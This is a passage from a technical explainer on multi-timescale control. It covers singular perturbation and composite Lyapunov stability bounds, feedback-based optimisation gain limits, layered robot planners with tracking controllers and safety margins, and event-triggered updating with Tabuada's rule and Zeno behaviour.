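The actuator is a harder limit, because the extra term can require large, sudden movements that a valve already fully open cannot make. Picallo and colleagues suggest slowing the outer loop then, which restores some of the separation. Their method suits a converter whose circuit values are well known and change little, but a larger ratio is safer for a steam valve that may start to stick.

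## Stability proofs for systems with slow and fast parts

The exact limits in the previous section came from linear equations, where stability depends only on the coefficients of a polynomial. Most plants are nonlinear and have no general test of that kind. Engineers instead use singular perturbation theory to study a system's slow and fast parts separately, then calculate how much faster the fast part must be for the whole system to be stable.

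### Splitting a system by speed

The theory starts from a standard form:

dx/dt = f(x, z)

ε dz/dt = g(x, z)

Here x stands for the slow variables, z for the fast ones, and ε is a small positive number. Since dz/dt = g/ε, z changes quickly unless g is close to zero.

The simple cascade with one lag fits this form. Let x be the distance of the level or temperature from its setpoint, let z be the flow multiplied by τ₁, and measure time in units of τ₁. The equations become

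dx/dt = z

ε dz/dt = −x − z

where ε = τ₂/τ₁. This is the inverse of the ratio in the previous section, so a cascade with a ratio of 10 has ε = 0.1.

Setting ε to zero turns the second equation of the standard form into g(x, z) = 0. Its solution, z = h(x), is the value to which the fast part settles for a given x. Substituting this into the first equation gives the reduced system, dx/dt = f(x, h(x)), which describes the slow part as if the fast part settled instantly. In the cascade, h(x) = −x and the reduced system is dx/dt = −x, the exponential decay that a perfect inner loop would produce.

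The boundary-layer system describes the fast part alone. It holds the slow state x constant and measures time in units of ε, which gives dz/dσ = g(x, z) with σ = t/ε. On this time scale, the fast part settles at a rate that does not depend on ε, while the slow part barely changes.

Tikhonov's theorem (1952) gives conditions under which the reduced system is a good approximation, listed in *Singular perturbation theory* (Bockmayr, 2014). The equation g(x, z) = 0 must have a single smooth solution h(x), and the fast part must return to it after a small disturbance. The reduced system must have a solution over some interval from 0 to T. The fast part must also start at a point from which the boundary-layer system converges to h(x).

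If these conditions hold, the slow variable approaches the reduced solution over the whole interval as ε shrinks to zero. The fast variable approaches h(x) only after a short initial period (Lobry, Sari and Touhami, 1998). Suppose the cascade starts one unit from its setpoint with no flow. With ε = 0.1, x stays within about 0.07 of the reduced solution, and with ε = 0.01 it stays within 0.01. The flow starts a full unit from its settled value no matter how small ε is, but it approaches that value faster when ε is smaller.

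The theorem covers only a finite time interval, so it does not rule out slow divergence later, and it does not give a specific value of ε that is small enough.

### Combining two Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function can close both gaps. It is a quantity that is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, and that falls along every motion of the system. The energy of a pendulum with friction is one example. If engineers can find such a function, they have proved stability without solving the equations.

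Saberi's doctoral thesis, *Stability and Control of Nonlinear Singularly Perturbed Systems* (1983), builds a Lyapunov function from two simpler functions. Saberi and Khalil published the method in *Quadratic-type Lyapunov functions for singularly perturbed systems* (1984). Saberi removed the requirement in Chow's earlier work that the boundary-layer system be linear.

The method starts with a Lyapunov function V(x) for the reduced system and another, W(x, z), for the boundary-layer system. Their weighted sum is the composite function

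ν = (1 − d)V + dW

where the weight d lies between 0 and 1. Each function falls when its own system runs alone. In the combined system neither part behaves ideally, because the fast part has not quite settled and the slow part does not stand still. The rate of change of ν therefore has two terms that pull it down and two that may push it up.

Let ψ measure the slow part's distance from rest, and φ the fast part's distance from h(x). With subscripts for derivatives, the four terms obey these bounds:

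V_x f(x, h(x)) ≤ −α₁ψ²

W_z g(x, z) ≤ −α₂φ²

V_x [f(x, z) − f(x, h(x))] ≤ β₁ψφ

W_x f(x, z) ≤ β₂ψφ + γφ²

The constants α₁ and α₂ measure how strongly each part returns to rest by itself, and β₁ measures how much an unsettled fast part disturbs the slow one. The fast part tracks a target h(x), which moves as the slow part moves. β₂ measures the target's movement due to the slow part's own distance from rest, and γ measures the movement that occurs because the fast part's error pushes the slow part.

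Adding the terms with their weights gives

dν/dt ≤ −(1 − d)α₁ψ² + [(1 − d)β₁ + dβ₂]ψφ − d(α₂/ε − γ)φ²

The middle term is the only one that can be positive once ε is small. The whole expression stays negative if the two outer coefficients, multiplied together, exceed a quarter of the square of the middle one:

d(1 − d)α₁(α₂/ε − γ) > ¼[(1 − d)β₁ + dβ₂]²

As ε shrinks, the left side grows without limit and the right side does not change, so the condition always holds for a small enough ε. The weight d = β₁/(β₁ + β₂) allows the largest one, which is

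ε* = α₁α₂/(α₁γ + β₁β₂)

The system is stable for every ε below ε*. This bound depends on the product β₁β₂, so the fast part can strongly disturb the slow one if the slow one barely moves the fast part's target.

The weight that gives the largest ε* may not be the best choice. If the bounds hold only near the resting point, the composite function also determines how large a disturbance the system provably recovers from. Saberi shows that a different weight may give a larger region of safe starting points but a smaller ε*. In an existing machine ε is fixed, so the region matters more than the largest possible ε*. He used the method this way to estimate which disturbances a synchronous generator on a large grid can recover from.

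### How cautious the bound is

The cascade with two inner lags is a useful test case, because its exact limit is known: it is stable if τ₁/τ₂ exceeds 1/2. Call the outputs of the two lags z₁ and z₂, scaled like the flow above. Then

dx/dt = z₂

ε dz₁/dt = −x − z₁

ε dz₂/dt = z₁ − z₂

Both outputs settle at −x, so the fast errors are e₁ = z₁ + x and e₂ = z₂ + x. A standard calculation for linear systems gives the Lyapunov function W = ¾e₁² + ½e₁e₂ + ½e₂² for the fast part, and we can use V = ½x² for the slow part. The constants follow directly from V and W.

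| Constant | Meaning in the cascade | Value |
|---|---|---|
| α₁ | The level's return to its setpoint when the flow obeys perfectly | 1 |
| α₂ | The flow's return to its setpoint when the level stands still | 1 |
| β₁ | The push that a flow error gives the level | 1 |
| β₂ | The shift in the flow setpoint due to the level's own error | 2.5 |
| γ | The shift in the flow setpoint due to the flow error itself | 2 |

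The bound is ε* = 1/(2 + 2.5) = 0.22, which guarantees stability if τ₁/τ₂ is above 4.5. This condition is nine times stricter than the exact limit.

Part of this caution comes from the four separate inequalities, which assume that every disturbance acts in its worst direction at the same time. An exact calculation of the same composite function's rate of change, with the same weight, shows that the function decreases at every ratio above 2. The remaining factor of four comes from the form of the function. At any ratio above 1/2, some quadratic Lyapunov function proves stability, but to find it an engineer has to analyse all three variables together, which the method was meant to avoid.

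The figure of 4.5 happens to lie inside the usual design range of 4 to 10, but it does not justify that range, because another choice of W would give another number. The bound also covers only stability, and this cascade still oscillates at 4.5.

A loop with a single inner lag can be stable even when it fails the composite bound. With V = ½x² and W = ½(z + x)², all five constants equal 1, so the formula requires a separation ratio above 2, yet the loop is stable at any ratio. The function ½x² + ½εz² proves this, because its rate of change is −z² for any ε. It can stop falling only while the flow is zero, and the flow can stay at zero only when the level is at its setpoint.

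### An optimiser that adjusts a running plant

A process plant's real-time optimiser usually calculates setpoints from a model. Feedback-based optimisation instead runs the optimisation algorithm as a slow controller. The simplest such algorithm is gradient descent, which keeps changing the plant's input u in the direction that lowers the cost function.

Finding that direction normally takes a model that predicts where the plant will settle for each input. The feedback version uses the plant's measured output instead. It still needs a model of the plant's sensitivity (how much the settled output changes per unit of input), but it does not need the values of constant disturbances, because the measurement already includes their effect.

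If the optimiser moves too quickly, it responds to measurements taken before the plant has settled from earlier changes. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the function (y² − 1)², which has minima at −1 and 1, and a plant that oscillates several times before it settles. From the same starting point, the output settled at the minimum that ordinary gradient descent would reach, settled at the other one, or diverged, depending only on the optimiser's gain. The Routh–Hurwitz test gives a gain limit of 0.25 for stability near either minimum, but below that limit the loop may still settle at the wrong one.

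In *Timescale Separation in Autonomous Optimization*, Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2019) calculated a safe gain for a wide class of plants. The plant must already be stable and must settle exponentially for every constant input. The cost must be smooth and must rise in all directions far from the optimum, but it need not be convex. The loop is then stable if the optimiser's gain k satisfies

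k < a/(ζL)

Here a measures how quickly the plant's Lyapunov function falls, and so how quickly the plant settles. ζ measures how much that function changes when the input moves, and L measures how much the optimiser's direction changes when the plant is away from its settled state. The cost function replaces V in the composite function. This gives the same formula as before, with α₁ = 1, α₂ = a, γ = 0 and β₁β₂ = kζL.

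Suppose the optimiser adjusts the setpoint of the tank's temperature loop, which has a time constant of 15 seconds, and the cost is half the squared distance from the most profitable temperature. Then a is 1/15 per second and the other two constants are 1, so the optimiser's time constant, 1/k, must exceed 15 seconds. This requirement is also stricter than necessary, because the equations have the same form as the one-lag cascade and are stable at any gain.

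Hauswirth and colleagues tested the bound on two random linear plants, each with 20 state variables and five inputs. The first became unstable only when the gain exceeded about 10 times the bound, and the second only above about 290 times. High gains brought little benefit even where the plants remained stable. The first plant converged about as fast as the idealised calculation predicted when the gain was at the bound, but the second converged much more slowly than predicted at 200 times the bound.

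The same bound holds when the inputs have limits, provided the optimiser stops pushing an input once it reaches its limit. The smoothness of the cost matters more than these limits. In a simulation where the cost had a kink, a point where its slope jumped, the loop did not converge to the optimum. Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which is popular for speeding up computer calculations, is also unsuitable because its gain in a feedback loop in effect grows without limit.

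*Timescale Separation Through the Lens of Operator Theory* (2026) extends the approach, using a different mathematical framework to tune feedback optimisers for plants whose low-level controller already makes neighbouring trajectories converge.

### Stacks with more than two layers

An engineer can apply the two-part method to a system with more than two layers by repeatedly grouping the layers into a slow part and a fast part. *A Lyapunov framework for nested dynamical systems on multiple time scales* (Subotić, Groß and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that handles any number of layers at once, developed for power grids dominated by electronic converters.

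They order the layers from slow to fast. Each layer may depend on all the slower layers but only on the next faster one. The reactor cascade in the previous section has this structure, since the coolant valve affects the reactor only through the flow and then the jacket. Each layer must also have a unique settled state for every state of the slower layers, and its own Lyapunov function with bounds like the four above.

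The composite function is again a weighted sum, with one term per layer. Subotić and colleagues collect the constants in a matrix and prove that the stack is stable if the matrix is positive definite. This condition extends the one on the three coefficients to many layers. Their guarantee covers every starting state except a set of zero volume, like the single position in which a pendulum balances upright.

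If each layer meets the assumptions, the stack can always be made stable by making each layer sufficiently faster than the one above. Engineers can also check a given stack one layer at a time, from the slowest down. At each step they calculate a convergence rate for all the layers checked so far, and the next layer has to settle fast enough relative to that rate. With two layers, the test reduces to the composite formula. With more layers, it compares each new layer with all those above it, whereas the rule of thumb for cascades compares only neighbours.

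The price of this convenience is more caution. Subotić and colleagues give an example with three layers and two parameters, one of which, κ, sets the speed of the fastest layer. With the other parameter, k, equal to 1, the system gives these thresholds:

| Test | Smallest κ |
|---|---|
| Stability of small motions around the resting points | 2.2 |
| Full matrix test | 14.4 |
| Layer-by-layer test | About 92 |

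The system is certainly unstable below 2.2, and the proof does not establish whether it is stable between 2.2 and 14.4. Subotić and colleagues estimate that the full test is too strict by at most a factor of 10 in this example, but the simpler test requires the fastest layer to be more than six times faster than the full test requires.

### Stability without separation

The compensated cascade of Picallo and colleagues was stable at any ratio because it had an extra term in the inner loop. Bianchi and Dörfler (2024), in *A Stability Condition for Online Feedback Optimization without Timescale Separation*, prove that an ordinary feedback optimiser, without such a term, keeps some plants stable at any gain, whether the optimiser is slower than the plant, equally fast or faster.

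Their proof also uses one function for the plant, V_p, and one for the optimiser, V_o, which measure how far each is from the optimum. They must satisfy

dV_p/dt ≤ −μ₁V_p + θ₁V_o

dV_o/dt ≤ k(−μ₂V_o + θ₂V_p)

The constants μ₁ and μ₂ measure how strongly each part damps its own error, and θ₁ and θ₂ how strongly each disturbs the other. The loop is stable for every gain k if

θ₁θ₂ < μ₁μ₂

Bianchi and Dörfler scale one of the two functions by a suitable constant, then take the larger of the two instead of their sum. The condition ensures that whichever is larger at a given moment is falling, because the smaller one's effect on it is too weak to stop the fall. The gain multiplies the whole second inequality, so changing it alters how quickly V_o falls but cannot turn a fall into a rise.

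The condition requires limited coupling instead of a difference in speed. Each part must damp itself more strongly than the other part disturbs it. The two-lag cascade cannot meet this condition because its level has no damping of its own, since dx/dt = z₂ contains no x. The level returns to its setpoint only because the flow responds.

An optimiser can have its own damping if its cost penalises the input. Suppose it adjusts the input u of a plant with two equal lags in series, whose output settles at u, and minimises ½(output − target)² + ½ρu². The penalty discourages large inputs, so the output settles at only 1/(1 + ρ) of the target.

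| Penalty ρ | Speed limit on the optimiser | Settled output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Time constant above half that of one lag | 100% of target |
| Just above 1/8 | None, by the Routh–Hurwitz test | 89% of target |
| Just above 1 | None, by the dominance argument | 50% of target |

Without a penalty, this is the two-lag cascade again. A penalty just above 1/8 removes the speed limit, but the dominance argument can prove this only when the penalty exceeds 1. An engineer who relied on the proof would give up half the target to choose the speed freely. Bianchi and Dörfler acknowledge that a large enough penalty always satisfies their condition but makes the result less than optimal. Some objectives already include a suitable penalty, for instance where energy is expensive, and then nothing extra is lost.

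They also simulated a plant with two state variables, for which the earlier bound of Hauswirth and colleagues allows only gains below 10.1. At a gain of 100, the input settled quickly each time the disturbance changed. At larger gains, the input still converged but overshot and oscillated, so the fastest controller was not necessarily the best.

The published example contains an error, probably a misprint in the output, that does not affect the theorem. With the output as printed, the condition sets a threshold of 0.198 for the cost's curvature in the input, but the actual curvature is 0.02, and the loop is unstable by the Routh–Hurwitz test at gains between about 112 and 2,260. If the output is the plant's second state variable instead of its first, the threshold becomes 0.0198, the value Bianchi and Dörfler give.

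Other designs change the optimiser to avoid the speed limit. *A Lyapunov-Based Small-Gain Theorem for Fixed-Time ISS* (2025) proves that a nonsmooth form of gradient descent can track a moving optimum without time-scale separation if the cost function has a suitable structure. *Removing Time-Scale Separation in Feedback-Based Optimization via Estimators* (2025) adds an estimator that uses a model to infer the plant's internal state and the disturbance acting on it, so the optimiser can run at any speed relative to the plant. But if the model leaves out the plant's fastest dynamics, the proof still requires those dynamics to be sufficiently faster than the rest of the plant.

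## Slow planners and fast tracking controllers

The proofs in the previous section assume that every layer acts continuously, but a robot's layers run on computers and act in steps. They also use different models. The planner, which corresponds to guidance in an aircraft, runs a few times a second on a simple model of the robot. The tracking controller below it uses a detailed model and corrects the motors hundreds of times a second. The planner needs the simpler model because it has to compare many possible futures, whereas the tracking controller only has to choose the next motor command.

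Such a stack can fail in two new ways. The plan may be out of date by the time the robot follows it, and the real robot may be unable to do what the simple model can do.

### One planning cycle

Rosolia, Singletary and Ames (2020), in *Unified Multi-Rate Control*, built a stack of this kind for a two-wheeled robot that balances like a Segway and searches a grid of cells for a sample. A desktop computer plans 20 times a second and sends the results over WiFi. The robot's own processor runs the tracking controller 800 times a second. One cycle has five steps:

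1. The robot estimates its position, heading, speed and tilt from wheel encoders and an inertial sensor.
2. The planner uses model predictive control (MPC) to find a sequence of wheel torques that would take a linear model of the robot to the next cell within all limits.
3. It sends down a reference trajectory and the torques for the next 50 milliseconds.
4. The robot holds those torques constant until the next plan. Meanwhile the tracking controller repeatedly compares the measured state with the reference and adds a correction to the torques.
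5. The planner receives the new measurement, and the next plan allows for the tracking error.

A third layer chooses the next cell each time the robot reaches one. When no plan can reach the new cell within the limits, the planner plans for the previous cell again. Rosolia and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this second planning problem always has a solution.

In simulation, planning took 12 milliseconds on average and about 30 at most, within the 50 available. Each fast correction took less than one millisecond.

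### How old a plan can get

The age of a plan is the time since the observation on which it was based. If the planner observes the world at time t and needs a latency L to calculate and deliver the plan, the plan takes effect at t + L. With an update period T, the next observation comes at t + T and the next plan takes effect at t + T + L. Just before that moment, the robot is still following a plan of age L + T. If the distance between the robot and an obstacle changes at a relative speed of at most v, it can change over that time by at most

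v(L + T)

In this example, a robot drives at 1 m/s towards a person who may walk towards it at up to 1.5 m/s. The table gives the largest possible error in the planner's estimate of the gap between them. The last column assumes that the person accelerates at no more than 2 m/s².

| Planner | Latency | Greatest plan age | Nothing predicted | Robot's motion predicted | Person's steady walk also predicted |
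|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Hz | 30 ms | 0.08 s | 0.20 m | 0.12 m | 0.01 m |
| 10 Hz | 100 ms | 0.2 s | 0.50 m | 0.30 m | 0.04 m |
| 2 Hz | 100 ms | 0.6 s | 1.50 m | 0.90 m | 0.36 m |

Prediction reduces error because only unexpected motion then contributes to it. In the last column, the error grows with the square of the plan's age, so prediction helps most when plans are recent.

The bound also gives the slowest planning rate that a task allows. If the designer can tolerate an error of 0.3 m and uses no prediction, the plan may be at most 0.12 seconds old. With 30 milliseconds of latency, the planner must then produce just over 11 plans a second. Each lost message adds another update period to the plan's age, so a single loss could add 1.25 m to the 2 Hz planner's error.

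The bound does not depend on the tracking controller's speed. Running the controller ten times as often would help the robot recover from a push, but the robot would still follow a path around where the person used to be. The bound also applies to learned planners, whose latency can be much longer.

### A held command acts as a delay

A command held constant for a period T ages from zero to T, so on average it lags a continuously changing command by T/2. For gradual motions, the planner's loop therefore behaves roughly as if it contained a pure delay of L + T/2. A planner that runs twice a second adds a quarter of a second of delay, even if it calculates instantly. For a robot that sways once every two seconds, that is an eighth of a cycle.

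The delay matters most when the planner itself has to correct an error. Suppose a planner sets the robot's velocity to its position error divided by 0.5 seconds. With continuous updates, the error would decay with a time constant of 0.5 seconds and the robot would never overshoot. If the planner instead holds each velocity for T seconds, each period multiplies the error by 1 − T/0.5. The robot overshoots if T exceeds 0.5, and the error grows without limit if T exceeds 1.

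These limits assume no latency. If each calculation takes a full update period T, the robot starts to overshoot when T exceeds 0.125 seconds and becomes unstable when T exceeds 0.5 seconds. With this delay, the loop's time constant must be at least four update periods to avoid overshoot.

If the planner sends a trajectory instead of a single target, the target moves between updates, so the robot does not lag behind a planned turn. The robot still has to wait for the next plan before it can go around a new obstacle.

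### Turning tracking error into a safety margin

If the tracking controller guarantees that the robot stays within a distance ε of the plan, the planner can keep the plan at least ε away from every wall. Control engineers call this kind of agreement between layers an assume–guarantee contract, and the planner's part of it constraint tightening. The contract lets them check each layer separately.

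*Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate ε when both models are linear. Its example is a robot in a maze. The detailed model includes position, velocity and acceleration, and its input is the rate of change of acceleration, limited to 2 in each direction. The planner's model includes only position and velocity, and its input is the acceleration, limited to 1. The planner can therefore command a sudden change in acceleration that the robot can only make gradually.

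Write x for the state of the detailed model, x̄ for the state of the planner's model and ū for the planner's input. The tracking controller is

u = Rū + Qx̄ + K(x − Px̄)

The matrix P maps the planner's state to a state of the detailed model. In the maze, that state has the same position and velocity as the planner's state, with zero acceleration. The first two terms pass on the planned motion, and the third pulls the robot back towards the plan.

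The guarantee comes from a relative of the Lyapunov function called a simulation function:

V = (x − Px̄)ᵀM(x − Px̄)

The matrix M is chosen so that V is never smaller than the squared distance between the robot and the plan. At each step of the tracking controller, V also obeys

V_next ≤ (1 − c)V + cγ²|ū|²

where c lies between 0 and 1 and γ depends on the models and the tracking controller. The right side is a weighted average, so V can never rise above the larger of its starting value and γ²ū_max², where ū_max is the largest input the planner may use. If the robot starts at rest on the plan, this gives

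ε = γū_max

Stamouli and colleagues use a weaker condition to define simulation functions, requiring only that V fall whenever it exceeds γ²|ū|². In discrete time, this condition allows V to jump from below the threshold to above it, a case missing from their proof of the bound. The result still holds because the functions they construct satisfy the stronger inequality.

Under the contract, the planner must keep its positions at least ε from the walls and limit its inputs so that the tracking controller has enough of the robot's input range left to correct an error of size ε. A planner that is allowed to accelerate harder needs a wider margin, because ε grows with ū_max.

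The narrowest corridors in the maze are 0.75 units wide. With the planner at 1 Hz and the tracking controller at 2 Hz, ε is at most 0.23, which leaves a strip at least 0.29 wide for the plan. If both run at 1 Hz, ε rises to 0.83 and no plan is possible. Stamouli and colleagues chose 2 Hz because, with their method of designing the controller, faster tracking reduces ε further but also reduces ū_max, which restricts the planner. Running the controller at twice the planner's rate was enough here, though most robots use a much larger ratio.

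The guarantees do not all hold at the same times:

| Guarantee | When it holds in the maze |
|---|---|
| The robot is within ε of the plan | Every half second |
| The robot's input is within its limits | Every half second |
| The robot is clear of the walls | Every second |

The planner checks its position against the walls only at its own steps, so the plan may curve towards a wall between steps. The guarantee on the input limits also covers times between these steps because Q is zero in this example, which means the input depends only on the planner's held command and the tracking error. With a nonzero Q, the input would also depend on the planner's changing state, and the guarantee would cover only the planner's steps.

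A wider margin can close part of the gap. If an acceleration of at most 1 is held for one second, the plan can depart from a straight line between two checked positions by at most 1/8 in each direction. On a straight corridor, adding this to ε gives a margin of 0.355. That is just under half the corridor's width, so a plan would still exist, and it would keep the robot clear of the walls at the half-second steps too. Stamouli and colleagues instead suggest limiting how quickly the planner's state may change.

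In the simulation, the robot left the planner's reduced region when the plan changed direction but never reached the unsafe area. The example includes no disturbances. The planner continues from its own simulated state and never receives the robot's measured position, so it would not respond if someone pushed the robot off course.

### A bound that works with any planner

The FaSTrack method allows for disturbances and nonlinear models. Herbert, Chen and colleagues (2017) demonstrated it in *FaSTrack* on a quadrotor model with ten state variables, which followed a path from a planner that explores space by growing a random tree. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021) generalised the method and supplied proofs in a longer paper, also called *FaSTrack*.

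They treat tracking as a game of pursuit. The planned point is the evader and may make any move the planner's model permits. The robot is the pursuer, and wind or other disturbances act against it within known limits. Solving the game gives a controller for the robot and the largest distance that can open up between the robot and the planned point under that controller.

Suppose the game is played along a straight line, where the planned point can move at up to 1 m/s and reverse instantly, while the robot can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². If both are at the same position and moving at 1 m/s when the point reverses, the robot needs a second to match the new velocity, and the gap grows to 1 m. The robot does better by trailing the point by 0.5 m. When the point reverses, it passes the robot and ends up 0.5 m away on the other side. The smallest bound on the gap that any controller can guarantee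 is therefore 0.5 m, or in general the square of the planned speed divided by the robot's acceleration. Halving the planned speed cuts the bound to 0.125 m.

Solving the game for a realistic robot takes too long to do while the robot is driving, so engineers solve it in advance. They don't need a map because the calculation uses only the difference between the two models. During operation, the robot enlarges each obstacle it senses by the bound and plans around the enlarged obstacles. It needs the special controller only when it nears the edge of the bound and can use any other controller the rest of the time.

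Engineers can use the same bound with different planners, because the game allows for the worst path any planner could send. The margin is therefore wider than necessary for a planner that never reverses suddenly. Stamouli and colleagues' bound is also independent of the path, but it depends on an input limit that the planner must stay within.

Sometimes the robot cannot keep up with the plan. If the planned point moves at 1.2 m/s and the robot can manage only 1 m/s, the gap may grow by 0.2 m every second. Chen and colleagues handle such cases with a bound on the gap that increases over time by a known amount. A plan followed for five seconds would then need an extra metre of clearance at its end, so frequent replanning reduces the space the robot needs.

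The guarantee depends on accurate sensing and on a detailed model that covers everything the robot can do and the worst disturbance it can face. The guarantee covers only how well the robot follows a plan, so engineers still have to make sure that the planner always has a safe plan to send.

### Joining the two layers' guarantees

Rosolia and Ames (2020), in *Multi-Rate Control Design Leveraging Control Barrier Functions and Model Predictive Control Policies*, make the existence of a next plan part of the contract. They require four properties:

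- Between updates, the fast controller keeps the robot within its limits.
- Between updates, it also keeps the tracking error within a fixed set.
- At each update, the planner has a permitted command for every state that the robot could have reached, given that error.
- After each update, the error between the robot and the new plan is again within the set.

The first two properties keep the robot safe until the next update, and the last two restore the conditions on which the first two depend. By induction, the robot stays within its limits indefinitely.

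Their fast controller secures the first two properties with barrier functions. A barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The controller must choose an input for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The robot may approach the edge, but the permitted speed of approach shrinks with the remaining distance, so h never becomes negative. At every step the controller solves a small optimisation problem for the smallest correction that satisfies this condition, both for the robot's state and for its tracking error. The proof assumes that the problem always has a solution and that the controller updates continuously. In the simulations it updated 1,000 times a second.

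The planner starts each plan from the measured state, so it needs no margin at the start. The margin widens over the plan because each period can add new error, even as feedback shrinks the old error. For the balancing robot, Rosolia and colleagues instead use a constant margin and let the planner start from any state within the error bound of the measured one, which takes less calculation while the robot is moving.

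They also divide the motors' torque between the layers. The planner may use only part of the range, and the rest is reserved for the tracking controller. A weak battery could eliminate this reserve and break the contract without changing either layer's update rate, much as the sticking valve did in the heated tank.

| Design | Source of the error bound | Includes disturbances | When position limits hold |
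|---|---|---|---|
| Stamouli and colleagues | Simulation function | No | At the planner's steps |
| FaSTrack | Pursuit game | Yes | At all times |
| Rosolia and Ames | Barrier function | No | At all times, with continuous fast updates |
| Rosolia and colleagues | Barrier function | No | At the planner's steps |

The balancing robot's position limits have the weaker guarantee because its barrier function covers only the tracking error. The planner runs at 20 Hz, so the gaps in the guarantee last 50 milliseconds, compared with a second in the maze. Rosolia and colleagues note that changing the fast controller would extend the guarantee to all times.

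### Tests with and without the fast layer

Rosolia and Ames compared their two-layer design with single planners on a simulated Segway that had to drive to a goal and stop. All of them planned five seconds ahead. The two-layer design planned twice a second, in steps of half a second, with a fast controller underneath. A single planner with a linear model overshot the goal, and one with a nonlinear model at 20 Hz oscillated before settling. A nonlinear planner at 100 Hz did about as well as the two-layer design, but it calculated 500 steps a hundred times a second, while the slow planner calculated 10 steps twice a second.

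In a second test, the Segway had to keep its rod within 0.78 radians, about 45 degrees, of upright. The two-layer design, now with a 10 Hz planner, kept the rod within this limit. Without the fast layer, linear and nonlinear planners running at 10 to 100 Hz all exceeded it, although they used the same tightened constraints. The margin created by the tightening was too small for these planners because it was sized for the tracking error that the fast controller guarantees. Rosolia and Ames acknowledge that other methods can give a single nonlinear planner a valid margin.

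They report computing times of about 0.1 seconds for the two-layer design and about one second for the linear planner at 100 Hz. If these are times per plan, the 100 Hz planner was a hundred times too slow to run on a real robot. The two-layer design would only just keep up, and its plans would be up to 0.2 seconds old.

The contract for the balancing robot allows a position error of at most two centimetres and a tilt error of at most 0.1 radians. Rosolia and colleagues compared the layered controller with a planner that had no fast layer and no safety margin, and the planner's tracking error exceeded the permitted limits in both simulation and hardware experiments. The comparison shows that the fast layer keeps the error within the contract's limits, but the two designs differed in more than their update rates, because the fast controller also has a nonlinear model that the planner lacks.

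Walking robots usually have another layer between the planner and the joints. The planner may treat a four-legged robot as a simple vehicle that drives forwards and turns. A whole-body controller then calculates forces and motor commands from the robot's full dynamics, and a simple controller at each joint corrects the remaining error. Matni and colleagues say that the whole-body controller runs at least 1,000 times a second, and that joint controllers can run faster because each can control its own motor without a model of the whole robot.

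A slower planner leaves more error for the layers below it to correct. In the balancing robot's simulation, the fast controller made only small corrections just after each update. These grew over the next 50 milliseconds, because the planner's linear model became less accurate as the robot moved away from the state at which it was calculated. If the next plan came late, the corrections would presumably keep growing until they used up the tracking controller's share of the torque. This sets a second limit on the age of a plan, even in an empty room. The robot reaches this limit later on a steady, straight run than in a sharp turn, because the linear model stays accurate for much longer.

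## Updating the slow layer only when an event calls for it

The planners in the previous section recalculate at fixed intervals. The interval has to be short enough for the sharpest turn, so on a long straight run the planner keeps producing nearly identical plans. Every update uses computing time, and often battery power or bandwidth on a shared network. An upper layer can save some of these resources by updating only when something has changed.

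Time-triggered updates follow a clock, whatever the process is doing. Event-triggered updates happen when a measurement meets a condition, for example when a robot strays ten centimetres from its plan. With self-triggered updates, the controller uses a model at each update to calculate when it will need the next one, so it doesn't have to monitor the process in between. If someone pushes the robot, an event-triggered planner can respond at once. A time-triggered planner responds at the next tick of its clock, and a self-triggered planner responds at the update time it calculated before the push.

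### Tabuada's rule

Suppose a controller should bring a variable x to zero and can set its rate of change, so that dx/dt = u. With continuous measurement, u = −x would shrink x with a time constant of 1. Instead, the controller measures x at time t_k and holds u = −x(t_k) until the next update. Meanwhile x moves away from the value the controller measured. Call the difference the drift:

e = x(t_k) − x(t)

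The controller in effect applies u = −(x + e), which is the right formula with an outdated measurement. The Lyapunov function V = ½x² then changes at the rate

dV/dt = −x² − xe ≤ −x² + |x||e|

so V falls as long as the drift is smaller than x itself. Tabuada (2007), in *Event-triggered real-time scheduling of stabilizing control tasks*, based a rule on this observation. The controller updates as soon as

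|e| ≥ σ|x|

where σ is a constant, here between 0 and 1. Each update resets the drift to zero, so the drift never exceeds σ|x| and dV/dt is at most −(1 − σ)x². With σ = 0.5, V is certain to fall at least half as fast as under continuous control. The rule also works for nonlinear systems if the designer has a Lyapunov function that shows how much drift the continuous controller can tolerate.

In the example, after a time s without an update, x has shrunk to (1 − s)x(t_k) and the drift has grown to s·x(t_k). The rule therefore fires when s = σ(1 − s), which gives a gap between updates of

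s = σ/(1 + σ)

At σ = 0.5 the controller updates every 1/3 of a time unit. As with the held velocity commands in the previous section, updating on a fixed clock keeps the system stable at any period below 2, which is twice the time constant. The event rule therefore updates six times as often as a clock at that limit. A period of 1 would be a better choice for the clock because it brings x to zero in a single step.

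The gap does not depend on x here, so the controller updates at regular intervals and the rule saves nothing. Postoyan, Sanfelice and Heemels, in *Explaining the “mystery” of periodicity in inter-transmission times*, found similar regularity in linear systems with two state variables when σ is small. If the continuously controlled system settles without oscillating, the gaps usually approach σ/|λ|, where λ is one of its poles. If it oscillates with angular frequency β, the gaps grow and shrink with a period close to π/β, whatever the starting state. One simulation of that length is then enough to estimate how many messages the rule will trigger.

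### Updates that pile up

Adding a constant disturbance gives dx/dt = u + 1. If x starts at −1 and σ = 0.5, the rule still triggers an update each time x has covered a third of its remaining distance to zero. Without the disturbance, each third took equally long because x slowed down as it approached zero. Now its speed never falls below 1, so the times between updates shrink from 0.17 to 0.13, 0.10, 0.08 and so on. Infinitely many updates occur within the first 0.66 time units.

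An event-triggered rule can call for infinitely many updates in a finite time, which no computer can carry out. Engineers call this Zeno behaviour, after the philosopher whose Achilles must cover infinitely many ever-shorter distances to catch a tortoise. Ruling it out is not enough, because gaps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on never fit infinitely many updates into a finite time but still become too short for any given machine. Designers therefore require the rule to guarantee a minimum inter-event time, a positive lower bound on the gap between successive updates.

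Tabuada's rule has one if no disturbance acts on the system. Chen, De Persis and colleagues (2025), in *Event-triggered control of nonlinear systems from data*, derive it from the ratio φ = |e|/|x|, which is zero just after an update and has to reach σ before the next. They show that

dφ/dt ≤ ℓ(1 + φ)²

where the constant ℓ measures how quickly the plant and its controller can change the state, relative to the state's size. Solving for the time at which φ reaches σ gives a gap of at least

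(1/ℓ) · σ/(1 + σ)

In the example, ℓ is 1 and the bound is exact. With the constant disturbance, no such ℓ exists, because x moves at a speed of about 1 even when x is almost zero.

### Where the savings come from

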